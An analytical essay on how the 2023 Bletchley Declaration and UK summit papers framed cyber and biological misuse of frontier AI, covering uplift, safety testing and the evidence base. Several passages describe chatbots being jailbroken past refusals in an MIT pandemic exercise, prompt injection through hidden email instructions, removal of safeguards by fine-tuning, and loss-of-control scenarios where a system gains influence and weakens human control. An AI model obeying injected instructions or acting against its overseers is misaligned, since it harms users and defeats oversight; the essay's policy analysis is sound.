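# Cyber and Biological Misuse in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration

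## The summit, its documents and the terms they use

The Bletchley Declaration is a short, non-binding statement on the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the governments wrote that they were especially concerned about the risks from the most capable AI systems in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. This choice of domains mattered because a smaller group of the governments agreed the next day to test new models for dangers, and testers have to know which dangers to look for first.

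The Declaration creates no legal duties. Its governments "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve", and they attach "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to much of what they resolve. It has no ratification procedure, no penalties and no body to monitor compliance. Its firmest promises are to cooperate on research into the most advanced systems and to meet again in 2024. A week after the summit, the UK's science and technology department told Parliament, in its *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that 28 governments had "signed" the Declaration, but the published text has no signatures, only a list of the countries "represented". A statement like this works mostly by directing attention, so the choice of harms it names matters more than it would in a treaty that imposed obligations.

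The declaration is also broad. The governments wrote that human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and accountability all needed attention. On the day of its release, Fortune (2023) described these passages as "broad strokes" that nonetheless acknowledged worries about AI's immediate effects.

The UK, under its then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of Britain's codebreakers. Officials had planned for about 100 participants, but the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that around 150 came from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. The first day was mostly roundtable discussions. On the second day, leaders representing ten countries and the EU met with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This smaller group agreed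 on *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair about examining new models before and after release. Eighteen of the Declaration's 28 countries, including China, India and Brazil, were not in the group. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body for testing models, at the summit.

### What the terms mean

Most of the vocabulary comes from papers the UK government wrote in the two months before the summit, and some of it is still in use. AISI, called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, gives "cyber misuse" and "dual use science" as examples of the domains it researches.

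The other terms depend on "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introductory guidance, defines it as very capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In late 2023 these were mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, which learn to predict the next word from enormous quantities of text.

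Because of the word "today's", the category changes as the technology does. An industry body that four AI companies had launched that July defined the term slightly differently, requiring a frontier model to exceed the best existing ones. *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called the term an undefinable moving target that left existing models out of regulation. The moving-target criticism applies to both definitions, but the criticism about existing models is weaker against the UK's, because "match" includes the best systems already on the market.

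The summit's scope also included some narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task or a small set of tasks. The UK government left out most narrow systems but included those with dangerous capabilities, and gave bioengineering models as its example. This matters for biology because specialised programs could already design proteins in 2023 that no chatbot could design by itself. A general-purpose model can make those programs easier to use, so the two kinds of system are hard to assess separately.

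*Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper officials wrote for the summit, groups the dangers of AI under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. The UK government explained the term in its introductory guidance, well before the Declaration's wording was final, and its first example was a "bad actor" getting help with biological or cyber-attacks.

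Loss of control means harm that arises because an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot correct it. It does not require a bad actor. Officials described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until it was very hard to take them back, or a system might act to gain influence and weaken human control. Officials added that experts disagreed about how likely this was, and that many thought it very unlikely.

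Societal harms include biased decisions, job disruption and a degraded information environment, in which people can no longer tell what to believe. The UK accepted that these harms were serious but wanted existing international bodies and national governments to deal with them, and planned the summit around the other two headings.

The headings in the discussion paper overlap. False news comes under misuse when someone spreads it on purpose, and under societal harms when a model produces it by accident. Hacking skill appears under both misuse and loss of control, because a criminal could exploit it and so, in principle, could an AI system acting on its own. A tester who measures that skill therefore learns something about both risks.

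"Dual-use" describes knowledge or capability that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a small online shop might show customers their receipts at a web address ending in the order number. If the programmer forgot to make the site check who is asking, anyone who changes the last digit can see a stranger's receipt. An AI model that can read the shop's code could point out the missing check. The programmer could use that answer to repair the site, while a snoop could use it to read other people's receipts until she notices. Both might type the same question and get the same answer, so a model that refused to discuss such flaws would also deny the programmer help.

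*Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a British government assessment that drew partly on intelligence material, ranked digital threats such as hacking as the most likely kind of risk and said in the same passage that AI would also improve the defences. In the life sciences, too, help with a failed laboratory experiment is useful to a student and could be useful to someone who intends harm. The discussion paper accordingly puts biological and chemical risks under the heading "Dual Use Science".

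A model's "uplift" is how much it improves a malicious person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with what existing tools such as web search already allow. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners could find the shop's flaw with a search engine, and 30 of 100 could do so with a model. The uplift is 10 people in 100. A test that counted only the 30 would make the model's effect look three times as large as it is. In 2023, the discussion paper acknowledged that studies of AI help with laboratory work did not yet control for what people could do with existing tools.

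A "safeguard" is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. The British papers also use the word "guardrails" in much the same sense. A "jailbreak" is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Officials noted that in 2023 simply prompting a model to respond affirmatively was often enough. If a company releases a model for anyone to download, a user may not need a jailbreak, because a modest amount of further training can remove the safeguards from the copy.

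"Safety testing", or evaluation, means measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, before or after release. The UK's guide to company practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), describes two main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score others can reproduce. In red teaming, testers act as an adversary and look for ways to compromise or misuse the system.

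Testers need to measure capability and safeguards separately, because a model that refuses every harmful request in a test may still be able to fulfil them. The guide therefore suggests also giving outside testers a version of the model without its safeguards, so they can see what a user could do if a jailbreak succeeded or if someone stole the model and removed its safeguards.

### The documents and their standing

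The summit's documents date from early September to the close of the meeting. In the first, published on 4 September, the UK government set out five objectives and gave one concrete example of a risk, the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. The introductory guidance followed on 25 September. On 19 October, Bloomberg's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft of the Declaration that the UK had circulated to those attending. The UK did not publish that draft, so its wording is known only from the article's quotations and summary.

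The discussion paper came out on 25 October, according to its publication page, or 26 October, according to a government news release of 27 October. The UK presented it as one part of a three-part report. The other two parts are now its annexes: Annex A, on future risks, by the Government Office for Science, and Annex B, the security assessment. The page now also has an Annex C, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The Government Office for Science prepared its scenarios to inform the summit, but the report is dated January 2024, and the government added it to the page only in April 2025. Delegates did not have it in that form, although Annex A already set out a range of scenarios.

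During the summit, the UK also published summaries of the first day's eight roundtables in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The first roundtable covered misuse, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity, and the third covered loss of control.

| Date (2023) | Document | Contents | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Summit ambitions | Five objectives, with biosecurity as the example of a risk | UK government announcement |
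| 25 September | Introduction to the summit | Scope and definitions; focus on misuse and loss of control | UK government guidance |
| 16 October | Draft communique, via Milligan and Deutsch | Early wording on cybersecurity and biotechnology | Unpublished draft, open to change |
| 25 October | Discussion paper, with Annexes A and B | Evidence on capabilities and risks | Disclaimer: not government policy |
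| 27 October | *Emerging processes* | Nine kinds of safety practice for AI companies | Disclaimer: not policy "that must be enacted" |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Shared view of risks; plans to cooperate | Agreed by 28 countries and the EU; non-binding |
| 1 November | Roundtable summaries | Main points of eight discussions | Disclaimer: issued as chair, not as UK policy |
| 2 November | Testing statement | Plan to test models before and after release | Chair's statement; ten countries, the EU and ten companies |
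| 2 November | Chair's summary | Account of both days and ideas for later summits | Chair's account, with some UK priorities |

These documents carry very different weight. The September papers set out what the British government wanted from the summit. The Declaration is a joint position, which the UK could propose but had to agree with the other signatories. A smaller group agreed the testing statement, which is more specific about what governments and companies would do, though it too consists of plans and shared ambitions.

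The disclaimers cover the discussion paper, the guide to company practice (*Emerging processes*) and the roundtable summaries. The government's web page for the discussion paper states that it "does not represent government policy", and in the paper itself officials added that it did not represent the views of the eight outside experts who had commented on it. In *Emerging processes*, the government gave companies a list of options and told them they were best placed to judge which applied to them. By the government's count, six companies published their own safety policies on the same day. The chair's summary lists seven, adding Inflection. GOV.UK labels the roundtable summaries "Policy paper", although the UK states on the same page that it is not publishing them as a policy document.

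Much of the chair's summary reports what unnamed participants said. Several suggested, for example, that existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. The UK also added its own priorities, "beyond its role as Chair", and did not always mark which points were its own. A sentence in the summary is therefore good evidence that someone raised an idea at Bletchley, but much weaker evidence that any particular government had adopted it.

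The Declaration expresses concern about biological and cyber misuse but gives no evidence for it. Almost all of the detailed case is in papers that carry a disclaimer and that the UK did not adopt as its policy, so a reader who wants to know why the UK thought these two fields dangerous has to rely on those papers.

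## How cyber and biological misuse became the summit's focus, to September 2023

Biological misuse was a marginal topic in British AI policy at the start of 2023. The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023, is mostly about how existing regulators should handle everyday uses of AI, such as shortlisting job applicants or pricing insurance. Ministers wanted regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. They planned no new law at first because they thought early legislation would burden businesses.

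In March, officials illustrated the risks with six invented cases, which concerned deepfake pornography, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, biased lending, eavesdropping household devices, disinformation and cyber-attack. They wrote that AI could automate and magnify cyber-attacks, and that language models already let hackers with little skill run phishing campaigns, which use deceptive messages to get malicious software onto a victim's computer. The summit would later leave bias and disinformation to others.

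The UK government mentioned biology in a different part of the white paper, where it described a planned central team to track risks that no single regulator covered. The team would watch for "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential threats from artificial general intelligence and "AI biosecurity risks". The government added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

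The government had a separate policy on biological security. In *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy*, a letter of 9 June to a parliamentary committee chair, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden (2023) explained that the government was updating its 2018 strategy to reflect changed risks and the lessons of COVID-19. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), published on 12 June, warned that online information and a growing number of skilled researchers had blurred the line between beneficial and harmful research. It also repeated an earlier official judgement that a terrorist group was likely to carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. But its opening account of risks and opportunities treated AI mainly as an asset, an industry that could help Britain build better detectors, vaccines and treatments.

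The government announced the summit in the same month. The Reuters story *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (Inquirer Technology, 2023) quotes its statement on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", but the quoted part does not mention biology or hacking. That summer, researchers and an AI company argued publicly and much more specifically that chatbots could help people misuse biology.

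### The evidence on biology

In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) described a one-hour exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They could use GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open-source models. Within the hour, the chatbots had named several pathogens and outlined how a person might try to obtain them. Two groups used jailbreaks from the internet to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

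The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, and participants could also search the web on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. The participants had heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, which probably helped them ask good questions. Soice and colleagues were open about much of this. They called their work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that it lacked replicate prompts and detailed records. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic.

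Even so, they concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified some. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because no one in the exercise did laboratory work, and a plan that looks plausible to a student may fail in the lab. The finding about refusals is better supported. The safeguards failed for beginners within an hour, and showing that doesn't require a control group.

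In the conceptual paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Oxford researcher Jonas Sandbrink separated the risks of large language models from those of what he called biological design tools, which are systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents. Language models explain existing knowledge to people who lack it, so they mainly increase the number of people who could do harm. Design tools mainly help people who are already skilled, and could let them make something worse than was possible before. Combining the two might give more people those greater capabilities.

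This matters for policy because the two risks need different tests. A tester would want to measure the uplift a chatbot gives beginners, but that test would reveal little about a design tool that only a specialist can operate.

Sandbrink also explained why information might not be enough. Laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", skills that people rarely write down. Some of these skills are physical, such as handling a pipette, and he thought AI assistants might hardly affect them. Others, such as undocumented adjustments to a protocol, can be put into words, so a good assistant might supply them. He drew on histories of weapons programmes that failed despite having trained scientists, but those cases cannot show what a chatbot would have changed. In a later revision, which cites the US executive order on AI of October 2023, Sandbrink still called the risks "largely speculative". He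 also noted that the MIT exercise had no internet-only group and called for studies that included one.

The third piece of evidence came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether systems like its own could help with the harder steps of causing biological harm, which require knowledge a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks. This was a more demanding question than the students had asked, because it tried to exclude help that a search engine could already give. Anthropic found that current systems could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, systems would fill in all of them in two to three years.

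Amodei described the findings only at what he called "a very coarse level of detail". He gave no number of tests, scoring method or error rate. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the dangerous steps that a chatbot gets right. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said that officials who had already received one found the results disquieting. Readers without a briefing had to rely on a developer's account of the results.

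Amodei based his forecast on the pace of AI progress. He estimated that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these figures give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or at least 30-fold over two years. But they measure only what goes into a model, so a forecast about biology also requires assuming that larger models would learn the missing steps. Amodei published nothing that would let an outsider check this assumption.

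The three sources were consistent with each other, but none published a measurement of uplift. Controlled studies came later. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, reports large gains for novices on computer-based tasks. In the summer of 2023, the public evidence justified testing models for biological risks but could not establish how large those risks were.

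There was even less evidence for hacking. Sandbrink and the MIT group were writing about biology, and Amodei said only that Anthropic suspected similar misuse "may be possible" in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains. The case for including cyber-attacks was that criminals already carried them out every day, and language models could already write code and persuasive emails.

### The American commitments

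Governments had begun to treat the two domains as a pair before the UK published its plans for the summit. On 21 July, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made voluntary commitments to the White House (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*). The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* described biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of "the most significant sources of AI risks" that testing would guard against. The Bletchley Declaration would use a similar pairing in November.

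The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), shows what the companies agreed to look for. In red teaming of major new releases they would give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to developing or acquiring weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding or exploiting software flaws
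- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They had no legal force, and the companies did not agree on a pass mark. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September. It kept the same five subjects but required companies to cover each one only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also changed the threshold from the best model in the industry to each company's own best model.

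Both versions list bias alongside weapons. The American approach emphasized biological and cyber risks without moving societal harms to another process, so the UK had an alternative to the division it made in September.

### The taskforce turns to the frontier

The UK had meanwhile been setting up a team that could do such testing. Computer Weekly traced the team to April 2023, when the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-writes an annual report on AI, to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described its mission as both leading safety research and seizing the technology's "extraordinary opportunities". The government modelled it on the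 Vaccine Taskforce, which had been free to move quickly during the pandemic.

By September the emphasis was on danger. In its first progress report, dated 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name and explained the change with two examples. An AI system that approached human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and one that got better at modelling biology could "escalate biosecurity threats". The taskforce cited no experiments for either example. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs on 19 September that the name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security", according to a statement on the UK Parliament website.

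Hogarth argued for a state team on the grounds that companies should not be "marking their own homework". But the state was poorly equipped to assess their work itself. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, when Hogarth arrived in June the science and technology department had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the team's researchers had more than 50 years' combined experience.

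National security officials were the largest group on the advisory board, making up three of its first seven members: the deputy national security adviser, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers. The others were Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit for the prime minister, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor.

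The taskforce's outside partners also had a clearer role in cybersecurity than in biology. At Trail of Bits, a security firm, Heidy Khlaaf would lead a study of how frontier AI affected hacking. She had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Another partner, ARC Evals, had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. No partner had a stated role in biology. The taskforce said it would work with RAND, an American research institute, but did not say that this work would cover biosecurity.

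The UK named biology as a priority some weeks before it announced a specialist partner to help test for biological misuse, though that announcement came before the summit. On 30 October, Hogarth (2023) reported 11 partner organisations working across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The partners listed in techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* include Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy that specialised in biosecurity.

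### The two September texts

The UK government published the summit's first scoping text on 4 September, three days before the taskforce's report. It wrote that the summit would focus on risks "created or significantly exacerbated" by the most powerful AI systems, particularly through their dangerous capabilities. The only example it gave was a biosecurity risk from "the proliferation of access to information".

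This worry about access matches the language-model half of Sandbrink's distinction, in which more people can reach existing knowledge. The MIT students had tried out this kind of access. New pathogens from design tools would be a different problem. The words "significantly exacerbated" also set a test much like uplift, since a risk qualifies only if powerful AI makes it notably worse. Nobody had publicly measured whether chatbots made biological risks notably worse.

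The announcement does not mention cybersecurity. It does not mention bias or job losses either, though officials did not rule them out. Officials gave no source for the biosecurity example and said only that the summit's objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering". The American commitments and the biology studies may well have influenced them, but the announcement does not show that they did.

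The UK government made the decision to concentrate on misuse and loss of control explicit in its 25 September introduction to the summit. GOV.UK dates the current version 31 October, so some of the wording may be later than the original. Under misuse, the government listed biological and cyber-attacks, "development of dangerous technologies, or critical system interference", and warned of loss of life. The entry for loss of control was much vaguer. It mentioned advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions, but gave no example of what might happen.

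Officials also wrote of the need to combat misuse "by non-state actors". This left out the possible use of AI by governments for biological weapons or hacking, although Sandbrink had suggested that better design tools could make biological weapons more attractive to states. Rival governments can discuss terrorists and criminals with each other more easily, which may have been part of the wording's appeal, but officials did not say so.

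### Why societal harms went to other forums

The same text left societal harms, including misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, to other bodies. Critics outside government soon objected to the narrow scope. The UK government had several arguments for it, some stronger than others.

One claim was that misuse and loss of control belonged among a small set of harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier". This is more convincing for loss of control, which requires a very capable system, than for misuse. The MIT students had used chatbots that were already public, and the white paper's unskilled hackers were using existing models. Officials also acknowledged that societal risks arise from AI "both at the frontier and not". The most advanced models could therefore produce both sorts of harm, and the difference was one of degree.

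Officials also argued that the summit should not duplicate other processes already dealing with societal risks. They named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had started that year. This argument is reasonable for bias, because equality and data protection law already applied to biased systems in Britain and regulators had relevant experience. It is weaker for automation, because none of the white paper's five principles is about job losses. The domestic process was also modest, since ministers had decided not to give the principles legal force at first.

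Biological weapons also had an international forum, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them. In its June strategy, the UK government had promised to work with allies to strengthen it. The existence of another forum therefore cannot by itself explain why the summit left bias to be handled elsewhere but kept biological misuse. A stronger argument would be that no intergovernmental body was testing whether commercial AI models could help with weapons, and that a treaty between states was badly suited to the job.

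Officials also gave urgency as a reason, writing of an "urgent need" for an international conversation about the novel challenges of misuse and loss of control. If the most urgent harms are those expected soonest, this reason favours the harms they left out. Amodei had put bias, privacy and misinformation among the short-term risks, which AI systems already posed or soon would, and large-scale biological misuse two to three years away. He still wanted national security risks to have "top priority in testing", because of "the mix of imminence and severity". That argument depends mostly on severity. A biased lending model can harm many people, but regulators can find and correct the fault, while nobody can reverse a pandemic. The government came close to this argument when it mentioned loss of life, but it did not compare probabilities, and in March it had classed AI biosecurity as a low-probability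 risk.

The practical argument was that a two-day meeting needed a small, focused discussion. This was a good reason to limit the agenda, but it would have applied equally to a summit about jobs or elections. Amodei had made an argument that favoured biology and hacking in particular, but the September text lacks it. He argued that governments have specialised knowledge of national security, so it would be natural for them to take a lead in testing there. The UK could use GCHQ's expertise to test hacking skill, but it had no such advantage over universities or charities in measuring bias.

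The division applied to the summit's agenda but did not bind British testers. The Frontier AI Taskforce had already arranged for the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to join on secondment and develop "social evaluations for frontier models".

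## What the UK's October 2023 papers claimed about biological and cyber misuse

In September 2023 the UK government named biological and cyber-attacks as priorities for the summit but published no evidence on either. It set out its case the week before the summit, in the discussion paper and its two original annexes. The discussion paper has a chapter on misuse, with parts on "dual use science", cyber and disinformation. Officials wrote in the introduction that they had focused on evidence for risks, and that some experts thought some of those risks were overstated. The paper is therefore closer to a case for more research than to a balanced estimate of the danger.

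The discussion paper's misuse chapter opens with a forecast that frontier AI would "almost certainly" continue to make attacks easier for less sophisticated people. The forecast comes from Annex B, the security assessment, where it covers everyone from fraudsters to terrorists. Because it appears just above the section on biology in the discussion paper, a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about biological weapons.

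### Dual-use science

Officials said chatbots could already give someone scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions suited to that person's needs. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can answer questions about the particular step a reader has not understood. Officials also said models had "some ability" to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has failed, is relevant to the tacit knowledge that Sandbrink had described as an obstacle.

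Models could do more when connected to other tools. Web search and scientific software let them look up and calculate more. Through a connection to laboratory robots, or to a "cloud lab" that customers operate remotely, they could instruct machines to carry out experiments. The two studies that officials cited for these claims were about chemistry, so they are only indirect evidence about biology.

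The UK government had excluded powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold from the scope of the discussion paper, but officials discussed them here. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and RFdiffusion designs new ones. According to officials, such tools could already produce new proteins with a single simple function and could help people engineer biological agents with a chosen set of properties. Developers often released the tools openly, which made safeguards hard to apply. A chatbot that could operate such a tool would be the combination that Sandbrink had warned about.

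The chapter's opening sentence refers to AI helping people to "design" biological or chemical weapons. Most of the evidence about chatbots, however, concerns explaining and giving instructions, while design was mainly done with specialised tools. The evidence for easier access therefore came from different systems from the evidence for new designs, and the claim that one person could have both was a forecast about combining those systems.

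Officials judged the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security to be "still limited" and wrote that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work. They expected better models and more laboratory automation to lower some of these barriers in the near future. They worried about existing systems mostly where the supply chains for biological and chemical materials already had weaknesses. If that is right, governments could reduce the risk by tightening those supply chains, whatever AI companies did about their models.

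The discussion paper weakens the biological case by admitting that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the risk, and that nobody yet knew whether frontier models gave people more help than web search and other existing tools. Officials placed the second admission in a passage about future capabilities, but it applies equally to the current ones listed a few paragraphs earlier.

The sourcing was also thin. Six of the sixteen notes in this part cite the same report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and all six list it as forthcoming. Officials relied on it for the claims about tailored knowledge and troubleshooting, the remaining barriers, and the disagreement among experts. They also wrote that "studies" had shown models giving instructions on how to acquire materials, but the note cites only one study, the limited classroom exercise at MIT.

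### Cyber

Officials were more definite about hacking. They wrote that frontier AI was likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse, and that anyone could potentially use it to launch faster, larger attacks.

A model could advise beginners on techniques, criticise their plans or find information about a target. Officials described the uplift from existing models as limited, because the models often made things up or gave unhelpful answers. They expected this uplift to grow as the models improved.

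AI let skilled attackers work faster. It had helped people write viruses that keep changing so that security software does not recognise them, which would previously have taken an expert much longer. The notes for this claim cite two published demonstrations, which show what was possible rather than what criminals were doing. Officials also had a 2022 report from Check Point, a security company, that users of underground forums claimed to be recreating malicious programs with ChatGPT in several programming languages. Forum users have reasons to boast, but their posts at least show that some of them were trying.

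The best-supported claim in the chapter is that criminals were already using AI for "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving away passwords, money or access. AI could gather details about a victim, imitate a trusted person's voice and write convincing "spear phishing" messages, which target one particular person. Officials cited a government survey of security breaches as evidence that most attackers get into an organisation by deceiving someone. Attackers therefore most needed fluent, persuasive text, which was what language models were best at writing.

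Officials also claimed that AI created new kinds of attack, giving the example of a program that behaves harmlessly until it recognises its intended victim. The demonstration they cited shows that AI can help hackers, but it dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

The UK government raised the possibility of future AI systems that could carry out cyber-attacks on their own. Officials were particularly concerned about programs that could copy themselves or keep improving their methods of attack. In 2023 this was a long way off. According to the discussion paper, AI agents, which are models set up to pursue a goal over many steps, often got stuck in loops. Officials cited tests by ARC Evals in which agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could not consistently list the top ten BBC news stories. The forecast depended on rapid progress, and by June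 2026 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, wrote that advanced AI had already transformed cybersecurity.

Defenders could use the same models, and officials did not claim to know which side would gain more. They thought AI was highly likely to help defenders notice unusual activity and scan for weaknesses. But they warned that defence might fall behind in the short term, because finding and repairing flaws might require much better models than existed then. A tool that helps both sides equally in finding flaws can still favour the attacker for a while, because the defender also has to repair them. In the example of the online shop with the missing check, a snoop only needs to find the flaw, while the programmer must also write a repair that does not break the rest of the site and install it before anyone takes advantage.

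Companies could also create new weaknesses by building AI into their own systems. One example is "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. An assistant that sorts a company's email might follow instructions hidden in a stranger's message. The attacker is then both targeting the model and using it as a tool, which has no close equivalent in biological misuse.

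### What officials wrote about safeguards

The UK government wrote in its discussion paper that users "frequently" used jailbreaks to get around the safeguards some models had against helping cybercriminals. Officials treated this as a general weakness of machine learning. Researchers had published thousands of papers on making models robust, meaning reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, without solving the problem. Models that could process images might be especially vulnerable, and researchers had found ways to generate jailbreaks automatically.

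Officials added that a company could lose control of a model's abilities even if it never released the model. Researchers had used answers from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only through its own service, to train an openly available model called Alpaca. Alpaca gained some of GPT-3.5's ability but did not have the same safety features.

The part on biology does not mention jailbreaks, a curious omission given how easily the MIT students had got past refusals.

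### Annex B and its probabilities

Annex B has a narrower scope. It covers the main threats to safety and security up to 2025 from generative AI, meaning systems that create new content such as text and images, and it excludes military uses. The UK government drew on intelligence assessments, research, expert advice and public sources, but published the annex without footnotes, so outside readers cannot tell which kind of source supports which judgement.

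Annex B has one advantage over the discussion paper, a "probability yardstick" that gives words such as "unlikely" a numerical range. The table lists each term with a judgement in which the annex uses it.

| Term | Probability | A judgement in Annex B that uses the term |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
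| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeds up some related technologies, including biotechnology |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Activists and lone actors use it for ideological, political or personal ends |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals take it up as fast as the general population |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Physical supply chains still hold back sophisticated physical attacks |

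Officials judged it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. On the yardstick, that means a chance of between one in four and about one in three. In everyday English, "unlikely" can mean that nobody need worry, so a minister who read the judgement without the scale could have prepared too little.

The yardstick has gaps between its bands, so an analyst who puts a risk at 38% has to choose between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". The forecast is also hard to score because officials did not define "fully automate". Readers could disagree about whether a program that breaks into a badly protected computer without help counts. The yardstick covers only likelihood, and a 30% chance of a serious event can matter more than a 90% chance of a minor one.

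Officials grouped the risks into three overlapping domains. They judged that digital risks, such as hacking and fraud, were the most likely up to 2025 and would have the highest impact. They expected risks to political systems and societies, such as voter manipulation, to become as significant as the digital ones. They said physical risks would "likely rise" as companies built AI into infrastructure and other physical systems.

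The ranking puts cyber-attacks in the group of risks that officials considered most likely and most damaging by 2025. Biological weapons fall outside that group, but the ranking does not give them an exact place. Its description of physical risks is about AI failing, or coming under attack, inside things like power networks and buildings. Biological weapons appear separately, under "weapon instruction", the last of six significant risks in a list that begins with cyber-attacks. Officials did not say that the list was in order of importance.

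Under the heading "weapon instruction", the UK government wrote that violent groups and individuals could use generative AI to assemble knowledge about physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. It said AI companies were building safeguards, but their effectiveness varied. Attackers would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge, but these had been getting easier to acquire, and AI could speed up that trend.

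Officials gave none of these statements about AI's contribution to weapons a probability from the yardstick. They wrote that people "can" use AI in this way and that it "could" lower the obstacles, and both words are compatible with almost any level of risk. Their firmest judgement in this area, however, was that it was almost certain, meaning at least 95% likely, that dependence on physical supply chains would still hold back terrorists who wanted to use generative AI for sophisticated attacks.

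In a hypothetical example, an attacker needs knowledge, materials and practical skill, and has a one in ten chance of obtaining each. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of obtaining all three. If AI raises the chance of obtaining the knowledge to one in two, the combined chance rises to five in 1,000. The risk is five times higher but still small, because the attacker is still unlikely to obtain both the materials and the skill. Someone could cite the fivefold increase to warn people about AI or the 0.5% chance to reassure them. Annex B gives neither a relative increase in risk nor an absolute probability.

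Officials also saw a realistic possibility that generative AI would speed up biotechnology by 2025, but thought the resulting increases in risk would likely come later. The short horizon therefore tends to favour cyber in the ranking. A longer one might have put biology higher, although the annex gives no basis for estimating how much higher.

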